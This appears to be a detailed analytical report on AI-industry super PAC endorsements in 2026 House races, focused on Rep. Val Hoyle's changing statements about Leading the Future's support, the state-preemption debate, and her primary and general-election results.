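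One ad for Hoyle said that she was "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs" and that she "doesn't back down." Wieder used the line, which has nothing to do with AI, as an example of how generic the AI groups' ads were, and found that both Leading the Future's network and Public First's mostly avoided the subject. In Utah, AI money paid for an ad that quoted Trump's praise of the Republican Celeste Maloy. In both states, the groups chose a message that would appeal to the party's own voters, regardless of its relevance to the sponsor's business.

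The main exception was Alex Bores's race in Manhattan, where Leading the Future's network did bring up AI. In an ad, it recalled Bores's past support from the convicted crypto executive Sam Bankman-Fried and asked whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids." The network was evidently willing to talk about AI when it could use the subject against an opponent. In the Oregon line that Wieder quoted, it praised Hoyle for standing up to a different industry and didn't mention AI.

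An Oregon voter who saw that line would have had little reason to connect it with AI companies or the question of who should regulate them. The ads may have made Hoyle slightly better liked, but they did not give voters a chance to judge Leading the Future's policy.

### Torres

Ritchie Torres represents part of the Bronx. Like the other two, he had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios, and he had cosponsored Brown's bill on election deception. He had said less publicly about preemption than Hoyle or Menendez, and his name does not appear on Matsui's letter of November 2025.

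A week later, Representative Yvette Clarke of Brooklyn sent the leaders of the two armed services committees a letter making the same demand as Matsui's. The Torres among its 44 signers is Norma Torres of California (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2025). Neither Hoyle nor Menendez signed Clarke's letter, though both had just signed Matsui's.

The two missing signatures do not show that Torres favored preemption. Most House Democrats did not sign Matsui's letter, and members decline to sign such letters for many reasons, including lack of time. House votes do not settle the question either, because none in 2025 was on preemption alone.

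Guardrails Alliance's *The endorsed*, a campaign page that mocks the candidates Leading the Future supports, calls Torres "an outspoken opponent of AI safety legislation." If that is right, Torres is the closest of the three to Leading the Future's position. But the page is campaign material, and its description of Menendez as willing to "carry water for the tech industry" fits badly with the bills he has introduced. Its label for Torres is also hard to reconcile with his support for Brown's bill, unless "AI safety" refers only to rules for the companies that build advanced systems.

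Torres did little to clear this up after the endorsement. His spokesperson, Benny Stanislawski, did not answer Transformer's specific questions about the group's support. Transformer reported exactly how much Think Big spent for Hoyle and mentioned no spending for Torres, but his primary was still more than five weeks away.

### Menendez

Menendez, whose district includes much of Hudson County, had done more legislative work on AI than the other two. In February 2026 he and August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI for Secure Networks Act. His office wrote in *Menendez, Pfluger Introduce Legislation to Protect Communities from AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) that the bill was meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of telecommunications networks while encouraging innovation in AI. The bill is close to what Leading the Future says it wants, since it is bipartisan and national and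 treats AI partly as a source of danger and partly as something to promote.

Menendez took a harder line on data centers. With Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, he introduced the PRICE Act, which would require AI data centers to generate renewable energy, and the Data Transparency Act, which would require collecting data on their environmental effects. Quiver Quantitative's *Menendez and Casar Introduce Legislation to Address Energy and Environmental Impacts* reproduces the announcement. These bills would put new obligations on the industry that funds the group. In June, after the endorsement, Menendez and Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to improve forecasts of electricity demand. In *Menendez and Balderson Applaud Advancement of Key Grid Reliability Bill*, Menendez's office again blamed AI data centers for part of the rise in household bills.

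AI industry money became an issue in Menendez's primary, as it had in Foushee's. After the industry began paying for ads supporting him, his opponent Mussab Ali accused him of "inviting MAGA-aligned dark money forces to bail him out," according to the New Jersey Globe's *All of a sudden the AI industry is spending big*. Ali said the ads showed that the incumbent was in trouble, and that the district needed someone who answered to its people instead of "billionaires, lobbyists, and corporate PACs." The April coalition had opened its letter with the same argument.

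Menendez's office had not replied when Transformer asked about the endorsement, but his campaign responded to Ali. His campaign manager, Ryan Eustace, told the New Jersey Globe that Menendez had "promised to take on powerful AI corporations and then did exactly that." Eustace was presumably referring to the data center bills, since he mentioned legislation to lower energy costs. He added that Ali knew Menendez had "no responsibility for what an independent expenditure does."

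Eustace was right about the law. Menendez could also cite a data center bill, whereas Foushee had left the matter to local leaders. But Ali had accused Menendez of welcoming the help, and Eustace promised only that the ads would not change how Menendez voted or what he fought for.

### Possible reasons for the choices

Agreement on policy may explain the endorsement of Torres, if his critics describe him correctly, but it does not explain the endorsements of Hoyle and Menendez. Both had opposed preemption in writing less than six months earlier, Hoyle in very strong words.

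The group does not appear to have ruled out candidates for opposing preemption. Clarke was one of the five Democrats whom advocacy organizations had asked in April to reject the group's support. She had signed Matsui's letter and organized the second one, in which she and her colleagues called a moratorium "wildly irresponsible" without federal legislation. Clarke, Hoyle and Menendez were the three signers of Matsui's letter among the eight House Democrats who received the April letter or won the group's endorsement in May. That is a little over a third, about the same share as among all House Democrats, though eight people are too few to prove anything.

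This is surprising given how the group treated Bores, who co-wrote a New York law similar in purpose to the California one that Matsui's signers praised. The difference may be that Bores had passed a state law, while Hoyle and Menendez had only defended the right of states to pass them. The group may also attack candidates it hopes to keep out of Congress and seek good relations with members who are likely to stay. Both explanations are guesses, but both could be true.

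A simpler reason is that Hoyle was likely to win. The network had spent about $2.6 million on two non-incumbent Democrats in Illinois, one of whom lost. It could spend much less to support an incumbent who had far more money than her opponents, and add a Democrat to its list of winners. This helps explain why the network turned to incumbents after March, but not why it chose Hoyle over the many other House Democrats who were just as secure.

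Leading the Future may have endorsed Menendez partly for his influence within the party. He was one of four regional vice chairs of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect House Democrats, as Rob Menendez (2025) announced on his campaign site. A group that wants allies in a future Democratic majority would have reason to get to know someone who helps to build it. Hoyle held no such position. Her committee work is not an obvious reason for her endorsement either, since the committee she talked about in her campaign was Transportation and Infrastructure.

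The group was probably not trying to stop Bird either. The industry's allies would not have wanted her as a colleague because she opposed data centers, but defeating a candidate with $2,500 in the bank did not require $292,419 of advertising.

Hoyle's links with labor are a better explanation. Leading the Future already had Republicans who favored a single national policy, and it needed Democrats to pass one. If a former labor commissioner with broad union support agreed to a federal law that overrode state laws, other Democrats would find it easier to do the same, and critics would find it harder to call the law a gift to the industry. This explanation fits Vlasto's talk of a broad coalition and the position of Matsui's signers, who were open to federal legislation. Hoyle gave much the same explanation within days. Transformer reports that she completed a questionnaire for Build American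 AI, but not what she wrote. Her answers would be the most useful evidence, because they might show whether she had told the network what kind of federal law she could accept.

Brian Roberts's view that AI super PACs elect "kindred spirits" does not fit Hoyle, who had called the group's main policy a backroom deal. Ian Vandewalker's idea of longer-term influence on members fits better, since friendly ads might make Hoyle grateful or lead her to hope for more help in a closer race. If that was the purpose, backing a critic of preemption made more sense than backing a supporter, whose vote the group could already expect.

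## Hoyle's changing statements, 8 to 13 May 2026

When a reporter asked Hoyle about Leading the Future's endorsement, she gave several answers within a few days, and the later ones were friendlier to the group. Almost all the evidence comes from one article in Transformer, an online publication about the politics of AI. Only the last answer comes directly from Hoyle, in a post on X.

### The order of events

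The endorsement became public on Friday 8 May, when Axios published *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. Think Big disclosed its spending for Hoyle the same day, and Transformer's campaign finance tracker showed it by Saturday. Hoyle does not appear to have commented over the weekend.

Transformer wrote that Hoyle distanced herself from Leading the Future "this week" and that Axios had reported the endorsement "last week." The article was online by Thursday 14 May, so her reply probably came on or after Monday 11 May. She posted her final wording on X shortly after 8 a.m. in Oregon on Wednesday 13 May, according to the creation time encoded in the post's identification number. Her earlier statements therefore probably date from Monday, Tuesday or early Wednesday.

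Hoyle first replied that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people." She said that her record "speaks for itself" and that she was "all for innovation, but not at the cost of people's well-being." Her spokesperson, Edward Walrod, said that she "did not seek out the endorsement" and learned of it only when the group announced it. He added that she did not "actively seek out" support from people who were not her constituents or from "groups that do not advance the common good."

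Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment, and Hoyle sent a replacement statement shortly afterward. "I refuse to ignore industry and deny workers a seat at the table," she wrote, because workers without a seat "are on the menu." She called AI "a reality," said that workers and consumers needed protection, and asked for "a broad federal framework based on common sense."

The campaign revised this statement several more times. Transformer does not say how many versions there were and quotes only the latest, in which Hoyle said that Leading the Future "endorsed me because they are working to build a broader coalition" on AI regulation. She added that people could not "put our heads in the sand and ignore the industry."

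The Corvallis Advocate's *AI Rankles Hoyle and DeSpain Rematch* (2026), a column by the Oregon political writer Randy Stapilus, includes the full text of the 13 May post. In it, Hoyle said she wanted to be "crystal clear." She combined the new opening with the older lines about the table and the menu, and added, "I'm glad to be a voice at the table." Otherwise, the post is almost identical to the last statement Transformer received.

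### What Hoyle changed

The table compares the three versions for which substantial text is available. Transformer published only extracts from the first two, so Hoyle may have said more in them.

| Subject | Original reply | Replacement statement | Post on X, 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Hoyle did not seek its endorsement (Walrod) | Not mentioned | It is building a broader coalition around AI regulation |
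| The AI industry | Innovation must not cost people their well-being | Hoyle refuses to ignore it | Nobody can afford to ignore it |
| Workers | AI must not harm them | They need protection and a seat at the table | They need a seat at the table |
| Consumers | Not mentioned separately | They need protection | They need protection |
| Level of regulation | Not specified | Federal | Federal |
| State AI laws | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
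| International competition | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The United States must not fall behind |

Hoyle called for regulation every time. She never suggested that companies could regulate themselves or that Congress could wait.

Workers also appear in every version, but what Hoyle wanted for them changed. At first, she wanted regulation to keep AI from harming them, and in the replacement statement, they still needed protection. By 13 May, she wanted federal regulation that "protects consumers" and "ensures that workers are part of the conversation." Hoyle didn't say whether this meant consulting workers or letting them bargain. Consultation alone would be a weaker promise, because workers could be consulted about automation and still lose their jobs. However, the labor movement used "a seat at the table" to mean bargaining, and a union that can bargain may get more for its members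 than a general rule would.

Hoyle did not mention state laws in any of the quoted versions of her statement, even before she turned to federal regulation. She came closest when she said that her record spoke for itself, since that record included her attacks in 2025 on the plan to block state AI laws. She left this remark out of the post, though it was the only hint that she and Leading the Future had been on opposite sides.

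### The resemblance to Leading the Future's statement

Hoyle's final wording resembles what Josh Vlasto, the group's co-leader, had told Axios on 8 May. Vlasto spoke of "a broad coalition of policymakers" and wanted a "national regulatory framework," which he hoped would win "the race against China." Hoyle spoke of "a broader coalition" and wanted "clear federal regulation." She also hoped that the United States would not "get left behind," a concern she had not raised in the earlier quotations.

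Hoyle's staff may simply have found the wording in Vlasto's statement, rather than getting it from the group. The statement had been public for days, and anyone who looked up the endorsement would have found it. The phrases are also common in debates about AI policy. The two statements differ in places, too, as Vlasto promised jobs for American workers, whereas Hoyle wanted workers to have a say. She also left out his line about "putting the politics and extremes aside," which would have been unusual for a progressive to say a week before a Democratic primary.

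Hoyle accepted the group's account of itself, which its critics dispute, when she wrote that Leading the Future was building a coalition "around AI regulation." She also stated its motive as a fact, although the group had declined to tell Transformer why it supported her in particular. She may have been paraphrasing Vlasto. Still, someone who knew the group only from her post would have thought it was campaigning for regulation, and would not have learned that it wanted to override state laws.

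### Whether a federal framework means preemption

A federal framework can leave room for stricter state laws. Congress sets a national minimum wage, for example, but lets states set higher ones, as Oregon does. It can also displace state rules with a single standard, as it largely does for private pension plans. Hoyle had enforced Oregon's wage laws as labor commissioner, so she knew from experience that federal and state rules can work side by side.

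Her call for "clear federal regulation" fits either model. It also fits Matsui's letter of November 2025, which left room for a strong federal law. Hoyle's replacement statement repeated the letter's phrase "common-sense framework," although the signers had used it to praise a state law, California's SB 53.

But by a federal framework, Leading the Future clearly meant preemption, which the White House framework its nonprofit supported also included. By May 2026, a politician who called for a federal framework but wanted states to keep their powers had good reason to say so. Hoyle didn't say that states should keep their powers, even in a post she meant to be clear.

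The omission was convenient for her because Leading the Future could read the post as support for a single national policy, while defenders of state laws could assume she had not changed her mind. Stapilus wrote in The Corvallis Advocate that it sounded like "keeping one foot in both sides of the argument." He also thought her relationship with the group didn't look like "a full-throated alliance," and still counted her as an opponent of federal efforts to block state AI laws. That was a fair reading of her record, but her May statements neither confirmed nor contradicted it. She could have settled the matter by saying whether Oregon should be free to adopt stricter rules than Congress.

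### Walrod's claim that Hoyle did not seek the endorsement

Walrod also told Transformer that the endorsement came after Hoyle completed a candidate questionnaire from Build American AI, the nonprofit that Leading the Future funds. This complicates his statement that she "did not seek out the endorsement."

The two statements can both be true. A campaign can answer a policy questionnaire without asking for support, and this one came from an organization with a different name from the super PAC's. A busy campaign might have filled it out without finding out who paid for it. Leading the Future gave the news exclusively to Axios, so Hoyle plausibly learned of the endorsement when everyone else did. Walrod also disclosed the questionnaire himself, which suggests he was not trying to hide it. Transformer reports this disclosure after the revised statements, so he may not have known about the questionnaire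 when he first replied.

Advocacy groups commonly use candidate questionnaires to decide whom to support, as an experienced politician would know. Build American AI's connection with Leading the Future had been public since at least November 2025. If the campaign knew of the connection, "did not seek" was true only in the narrow sense that Hoyle had not asked for the endorsement outright. She had made herself available for support, even if she did not know it was coming.

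The correct reading depends on facts that are not public, including when Hoyle received the questionnaire, who answered it, whether Build American AI explained its purpose and, most importantly, what the answers were. If she told the nonprofit that she favored a single national law, her later statements were closer to her established position than her original reply was. If she defended state laws in the questionnaire, Leading the Future endorsed her anyway, and her silence about those laws on 13 May would look more like a concession.

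Walrod clearly implied that Leading the Future was one of the "groups that do not advance the common good", though he did not say so directly. He used the phrase while explaining why Hoyle had not sought the group's endorsement. The remark was harsher than anything in Hoyle's own reply, and the later statements contained nothing like it.

He also exaggerated when he credited Hoyle with "one of the strongest records in Congress to regulate AI to protect people." She had a respectable record, having opposed the ban on state laws and cosponsored two bills on election misinformation, but Menendez had introduced several AI-related bills.

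### Walrod's claim that the group had spent no money

Walrod said of Leading the Future that "we have not received any money from this PAC." He said the PAC had not spent any on Hoyle either, as far as the campaign knew or could tell from "public disclosure." "There's no finances to necessarily reject here," he said.

He was right that Hoyle had received no money, though super PACs are not allowed to give to candidates. Leading the Future had not bought ads for her in its own name either. But Think Big, which it funds, had been reporting spending in support of Hoyle since 8 May. Guardrails Alliance's *The endorsed · Class of 2026* calls this "one of the clearest examples of LTF's downstream money reaching congressional races."

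Walrod could have missed the connection between Think Big and Leading the Future. A search of federal records for Leading the Future would have found no ads for Hoyle, and Think Big's rapid reports do not name its donors. The ads were also easy to overlook, since nothing in the line Wieder quoted pointed to the AI industry. Citation Needed, which collects AI-funded political ads mostly by hand, had found none from this race as late as June, although it had recorded the spending. Transformer acknowledged that the link might have "passed Hoyle's team by."

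That explanation is less convincing because Walrod could have searched for the candidate instead of the group. By 9 May, at least two days before the probable date of his reply, Transformer's tracker listed $275,556 under Hoyle's district, all of it in support of her. The federal disclosure behind that figure was public. No other outside group was spending to support Hoyle, and campaigns usually monitor outside money in their own races. Walrod had also cited public disclosure as a reason to believe him, so he could reasonably have been expected to check it.

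Walrod still seems more likely to have been careless than deceitful, because he was speaking to the publication that ran the tracker and could hardly have hoped to fool it about a figure on its own site. Or he may have known about Think Big and chosen to answer only for "this PAC." Either way, a voter who heard that Leading the Future had spent nothing on Hoyle would have gotten the wrong idea.

He concluded that there was nothing to reject, but that was true only of contributions. Hoyle could still have said publicly that she did not want Think Big's help, as Paul Kendrick had done with Meta's committee in Illinois.

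### How much of a reversal it was

Transformer's headline says that Hoyle "backtracked," and the line below it says that she "went back and forth." The article says that she issued "a hasty reversal," but later says more cautiously that she and Walrod "appeared to backtrack."

Hoyle never rejected the endorsement, so "reversal" is too strong if it means that she first rejected it and then accepted it. The words Transformer quoted from her original reply do not mention Leading the Future. Transformer argued that her call for regulation "would be reasonably interpreted as a criticism" of the group, because of concern that its donors put the industry's growth ahead of jobs and safety. That inference is fair, but the group says it also wants federal regulation and protection for the public, so it could have agreed with most of what she said. Hoyle also did not fully embrace the group on 13 May,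 when she explained the endorsement without thanking the group for it or promising to support its policies.

Hoyle did not reverse her policy position either. A person can believe both that AI must not harm workers and that Congress should pass clear regulations, and she had not ruled out a federal law when she attacked preemption in 2025.

The campaign's attitude to the group did change, and Hoyle stopped keeping her distance from it. Walrod first hinted that the group did not serve the common good, but Hoyle later described its work as an effort to build support for regulation. She also defended working with the industry, which she had not done in her original reply. This was a significant and very quick change of tone for a politician who depends on unions.

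The reason for the change is less clear. It came soon after Transformer contacted Leading the Future, so somebody from the group may have called the campaign, though there is no public evidence of such a call. The timing also allows for other explanations. Transformer may have gone back to the campaign with further questions, which could have led Walrod to find the questionnaire. Hoyle or a senior adviser may have read the original reply and worried about offending a group that supported her. Or the campaign may have realized that its answer was hard to reconcile with a questionnaire it had filled out voluntarily.

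The group had little left to withhold in the primary, because Think Big had disclosed nearly all of its spending before Hoyle said anything. If she was worried about losing its help, she was more likely thinking of November, when she would face a closer race. The group could also have spent money against her, as it had against Alex Bores. No such threat is on record, but a member of Congress would see the risk without one. This would be the kind of influence Ian Vandewalker described.

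Think Big disclosed nearly $17,000 more for Hoyle between 9 May and the publication of the article. Without exact dates for her statements, it is unclear whether the money came before or after she changed her tone. It was a small addition to a campaign already under way, so it is weak evidence that the group rewarded her.

### The reliability of the account

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer. Most of Transformer's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to the publication's *Editorial standards and ethics*. Transformer openly takes the view that AI may soon "radically reshape society" and could pose serious risks. It says its funders do not choose or review its stories.

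Leading the Future's supporters might still object to the source. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that the foundation had ties to Anthropic, which funds Leading the Future's rival, Public First. He also described a dispute between the Tarbell Center and OpenAI, whose president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors. After NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it, OpenAI complained that a Tarbell fellowship had paid the story's author and that one of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was among Tarbell's funders. NBC added a disclosure.

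OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting. Tarbell said it never directs its fellows' coverage, and Coefficient Giving also denied any role in it. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to "think twice" before taking on journalists paid by an organization with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, had briefly employed a Tarbell fellow that year and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

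There is no sign that Transformer invented or altered a quotation. Any bias would more likely show in its choice of subject and in words such as "reversal." In the same article, Transformer covers the trouble that Public First's money had caused for Valerie Foushee and Scott Wiener, and gives Walrod the benefit of the doubt about Think Big. A publication trying to harm only one side would probably have left both out.

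Transformer's editorial rules also help explain why the change became visible. Its right-of-reply policy requires reporters to contact any person or company they are about to criticize, so the request to Leading the Future was routine and not a sign that anyone was trying to provoke a quarrel. Conversations are on the record unless both sides agree otherwise beforehand, and reporters do not let sources approve their quotes. Hoyle's campaign could therefore send new statements but could not make the reporter discard the original, whereas under looser rules readers might have seen only the final version.

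Other sources confirm parts of Transformer's account. Hoyle's post contains the final wording, and her wish to be "crystal clear" makes more sense if she had been less clear before. Citation Needed's count of the spending agrees with Transformer's. But Transformer is the only source for the original reply, the replacement statement, the questionnaire and the order of events. Stapilus repeated some of Walrod's remarks in September, but he took them from the same article. Transformer also did not print its questions. Hoyle's original reply was a direct answer if the reporter asked only about AI policy, but it was evasive if the reporter asked whether she welcomed the endorsement.

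### Reactions in the days before the primary

Leading the Future did not publicly complain about Hoyle's original reply. Vlasto only repeated his earlier statement to Transformer and did not respond to what she had said. This was sensible for the group, since a public argument would have drawn attention to a candidate's doubts about its support.

Melissa Bird, Hoyle's main opponent in the primary, had already complained about corporate PAC money and data centers, which gave her clear grounds to criticize the endorsement. But Transformer quoted no reaction from her to the endorsement or to Hoyle's changing statements, and she does not seem to have made an issue of them elsewhere. With very little money and less than a week left before the primary, she could have done little to tell voters about them.

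Torres and Menendez had avoided the problem by saying almost nothing. Of the three campaigns, only Hoyle's discussed the endorsement with Transformer in any detail, and she alone was in trouble when the article appeared.

Hoyle won the primary on 19 May, six days after her post. In her campaign's announcement, *Rep. Val Hoyle Wins OR-4 Primary* (2026), which lists Walrod as the press contact, she thanked her opponents and said that "the real fight starts now." She said workers' protections, abortion access and fair elections were among the things at stake in November, but did not mention AI or Leading the Future.

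## How the endorsement figured in Hoyle's campaign to November

Hoyle easily won the Democratic primary on 19 May, and there is little sign that Leading the Future's endorsement lost her votes. It caused her more trouble in September, when her Republican opponent, Monique DeSpain, used Think Big's spending in a television ad about data centers. Hoyle still led DeSpain by about 11 percentage points on election night.

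### The May primary

Shortly after 8 p.m. on primary day, Hoyle had nearly 78 percent of the vote, Melissa Bird nearly 19 percent and Dan Bahlen almost 3 percent, according to Maldonado's *Hoyle headed to rematch with GOP challenger DeSpain* (2026). By the following evening, with about three-quarters of the vote counted, Hoyle had 49,271 votes (77.4 percent), Bird 12,262 (19.3 percent) and Bahlen 1,693 (2.7 percent). Bird trailed by 37,009 votes with only about 21,000 left to count, too few for her to catch up.

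Oregon was due to start mailing ballots on 29 April, about two weeks before Transformer published its article on Hoyle's changing statements. Some people had probably voted by then, but others still had five days to decide. If the article had hurt Hoyle, she should have done worse among late voters. Oregon's first results come mostly from ballots that arrive before election day, and later updates include more late ballots. Hoyle's share fell by only about half a point between the first results and the later count. This is a rough test because some counties count faster than others, but a large shift would probably have shown up.

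The simplest explanation is that few voters knew about the endorsement, which Bird could not afford to advertise. Maldonado's report on the result did not mention AI.

DeSpain won the Republican nomination with about 87 percent of the vote. In late April, she had about $247,000 in her campaign account, half of what Hoyle had and less than Think Big spent on Hoyle's primary.

### Oregon's dispute over data centers

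On the day Hoyle won her primary, Janeen Sollman, another Oregon Democrat, lost hers after a campaign about data centers. Sollman chaired the state Senate's energy and environment committee and represented Hillsboro, a center of the technology industry west of Portland. Willamette Week's *Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest* (2026) reported that Hillsboro had 21 active data center sites and gave them about $85 million a year in tax breaks. Sollman had sponsored a bill to open 1,700 acres near the city to development and allow some new data centers. She withdrew it, but her challenger, educator Myrna Muñoz, kept attacking her for having supported it.

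Sollman had also angered labor unions by opposing unemployment pay for striking public workers, and progressive groups she had alienated paid for ads against her. But those groups made their ads about data centers, the subject Sollman said voters overwhelmingly wanted to discuss when she knocked on 2,700 doors. The issue could evidently hurt an Oregon Democrat if an opponent had the money to raise it and a specific decision to criticize. Bird also opposed data centers but had neither the money nor such a decision to criticize.

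By June, residents of Prineville and Boardman, which had long hosted data centers, were demanding new restrictions on them, and some people in La Pine and inner Portland were also opposed. None of these places is in Hoyle's district, but the dispute had also reached the governor's race between the Democratic incumbent, Tina Kotek, and the Republican Christine Drazan. *Data centers emerge as flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan in Oregon governor’s race* (Nanguneri, 2026) described a growing backlash among voters of both parties.

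In late August, the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 people whether they would oppose an AI data center in their community. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that 65 percent would, including 76 percent of Democrats, 71 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans. This broad opposition made the issue attractive to DeSpain, a Republican running in a Democratic district, because she could use it to appeal to people who disagreed with her about almost everything else.

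### DeSpain's ad and the spending record

DeSpain released her first television ad of the general election on 15 September. KEPW – Whole Community News' *DeSpain TV spot hits Hoyle on data centers* (2026) reproduces the script and the press release. A narrator says, over pictures of Oregon's forests, rivers and homes, that big tech sees "land to develop, water to consume, power to burn." She says that Hoyle, like Kotek, has "taken thousands from the AI companies driving the data center boom," while DeSpain "hasn't taken a dime from big tech." Of the companies, she says, "They get massive tax breaks. We get higher bills."

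In the press release, DeSpain went further. She called Hoyle's conduct "political corruption, plain and simple," and put the amount at "more than $275,000."

The word "taken" is wrong because the money was Think Big's independent spending, which Hoyle never received. DeSpain's campaign based the claim on Axios's 8 May report on the endorsement. Hoyle did accept contributions from PACs with corporate funding, as Bird had complained, but the campaign did not cite them. The comparison with Kotek also obscures the fact that Oregon law, unlike federal law, lets companies give directly to candidates.

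"AI companies" is also inaccurate, though less seriously. Perplexity, the one AI company among Leading the Future's donors, had supplied about 0.1 percent of what the group raised by the end of March. That share of the spending on Hoyle would be less than $400. Still, most voters would not care whether the money came from AI companies or from the people who own and run them.

On the day of the endorsement, Think Big disclosed $275,000 in spending. *AI, data centers take center stage in rematch* (2026), a report by the Eugene public radio station KLCC that Oregon Public Broadcasting republished, gives a later total of $292,419. The money paid for digital advertising, text messages and a video. The video appears to use footage from Hoyle's 2022 campaign that was publicly available on her website, so Think Big would not have needed her help to make it.

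DeSpain's most serious charge was that Hoyle had given the industry "a congresswoman who answers their calls" in return, but DeSpain offered no evidence of an exchange. Local governments, not members of Congress, grant tax breaks like Hillsboro's, and Hoyle had opposed the industry's main demand in Congress, the ban on state AI laws. Her friendlier statements about the group in May may have made the charge somewhat more plausible, but they are not evidence of a deal.

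An accurate ad could have said that a super PAC funded by AI investors had spent $292,000 to help Hoyle. But DeSpain probably lost little by exaggerating, because Hoyle then had to explain how independent expenditures work, which is hard to do in a 30-second reply.

Think Big had given DeSpain material for an attack but had done little that Hoyle needed. It had spent nothing more by 23 September, according to the figure Randy Stapilus cited in his Corvallis Advocate column. If Hoyle had softened her tone in May hoping for more help in the autumn, none had arrived by the time DeSpain's ad aired on television.

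### Hoyle's reply and the criticism of both candidates

Hoyle answered the ad in an interview with KLCC on 17 September. She called DeSpain "desperate" and said she had accepted no money from AI companies and did not control independent expenditures in her race. This was a better answer than her spokesperson's in May, because it acknowledged the spending. But she did not object to the spending in the published remarks, and her defense would have been stronger if she had publicly asked the group to stay away.

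"Nobody is going to buy my vote, and my record speaks for itself," Hoyle told KLCC. The second half repeats her first reply to Transformer. She also said that the industry did not agree with all of her positions, which she had not said in her post on 13 May. She still wanted federal legislation "quickly," with "clear guardrails," and said that the industry wanted clarity too. As in May, she did not mention state laws in any of her quoted remarks.

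DeSpain told KLCC that Hoyle had flip-flopped on AI and data centers. She said Oregonians deserved "a real seat at the table," the phrase Hoyle had used about workers, and that communities should have the power to reject a data center.

Stapilus thought neither candidate had been very clear, but added that most other candidates for Congress, in Oregon and elsewhere, hadn't been either. He found it odd that DeSpain, a presumably pro-business Republican, would complain about land, water and power, and pointed out that her ad did not explain what she would do about AI or data centers. Her website did not seem to mention either subject, and she wrote there that prosperity "requires government to get out of the way." President Trump, the leader of her party, was also one of the strongest supporters of unrestricted AI development.

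His criticism of DeSpain's ad and website is fair, but he overlooked what she had told KLCC. Giving communities a veto over data centers is a definite and fairly strict policy, but it concerns land use and would not affect how companies develop or sell AI.

Hoyle had a longer record on AI than DeSpain, but she had still not said whether she would accept a federal law that overrode state laws. That was the most important question for voters who wanted to know what Leading the Future might gain from her re-election.

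### The two bills Hoyle named

Hoyle told KLCC that she had co-sponsored or voted for several bills on AI and data centers. KLCC's report names two, the Ratepayer Protection Act and the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The two bills would impose very different requirements on the industry.

Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act on 18 June, according to the bill's record, U.S. Congress' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). It would make states consider a federal standard under which data centers, not other customers, pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September, the day after DeSpain released her ad. The three members who voted no, according to Roll Call, were all Democrats, and Hoyle was not among them. She almost certainly voted for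 the bill, since she cited it the next day as one she had supported. It is unconfirmed whether she was also one of its seven Democratic co-sponsors.

The vote shows little about her independence from the industry, because nearly everyone in the House voted the same way. The bill was also weak. It required states to consider the standard but let them reject it, and it had no enforcement provision. Martin Heinrich, the top Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, said that it "does nothing to meaningfully address" the rising costs. Allison Clements, a former federal energy commissioner, thought it useful as a sign of bipartisan support for what states and cities were already doing, but expected its direct effects to be limited. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reported that Senate Democrats then blocked the bill because they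 thought it did not go far enough.

The bill does not conflict with Leading the Future's aims. It would write into law parts of a voluntary White House pledge that more than 300 utilities, data center operators and others had already signed. It deals with electricity bills and does not regulate the development of AI models. An industry facing protests over its power use might even welcome it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 3 September, is far more radical. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The regulator would be a new Department of Artificial Intelligence,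 according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

The bill defines superintelligence broadly. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarize the definition as including any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first part could cover systems that leading companies are already building.

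Hoyle could not have voted for this bill before the interview. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill was unveiled on 23 September, six days after she spoke to KLCC. On 3 September, Sanders's office was calling it "forthcoming legislation." She may have agreed in advance to co-sponsor it, as members of Congress often do, but her own account is the only evidence that she did.

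If Hoyle did support Sanders and Casar's bill, she took a position that Leading the Future could hardly accept. The group had warned since its launch against unduly delaying AI development, and the bill would delay the most advanced development by law. Sanders and Casar wanted national rules, as the group did, but the group's donors would presumably spend heavily to prevent the kind they proposed. Hoyle's support would therefore be the best evidence that the group's money had not bought her agreement.

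Supporting the bill would have carried little political risk for her, though. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, so the bill was unlikely to become law before the election, and she named it only after DeSpain had begun to attack her over AI money. She may have held the view for some time, or she may have wanted a quick answer to the charge. Her vote on a bill that could pass, especially one that included preemption, would be a better test of her position.

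### The November result and the comparison with 2024

On election night, 3 November, Hoyle had 54 percent of the vote and DeSpain 43 percent, according to OPB's *Democratic incumbent Val Hoyle ahead in race* (2026). Justin Filip of the Pacific Green Party, who criticized Hoyle from the left, had 3 percent. These figures were preliminary, but late ballots were very unlikely to reverse an 11-point lead. The Cook Political Report had rated the district solidly Democratic, although forecasters had seen it as a toss-up in earlier elections.

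Hoyle's margin grew by about three points from 2024, when she beat DeSpain by nearly eight. Her support did not collapse, but the AI money could still have lost her some votes, since she might have gained more without it. Filip's 3 percent suggests that few left-leaning voters left her for the Greens, though some may have stayed home.

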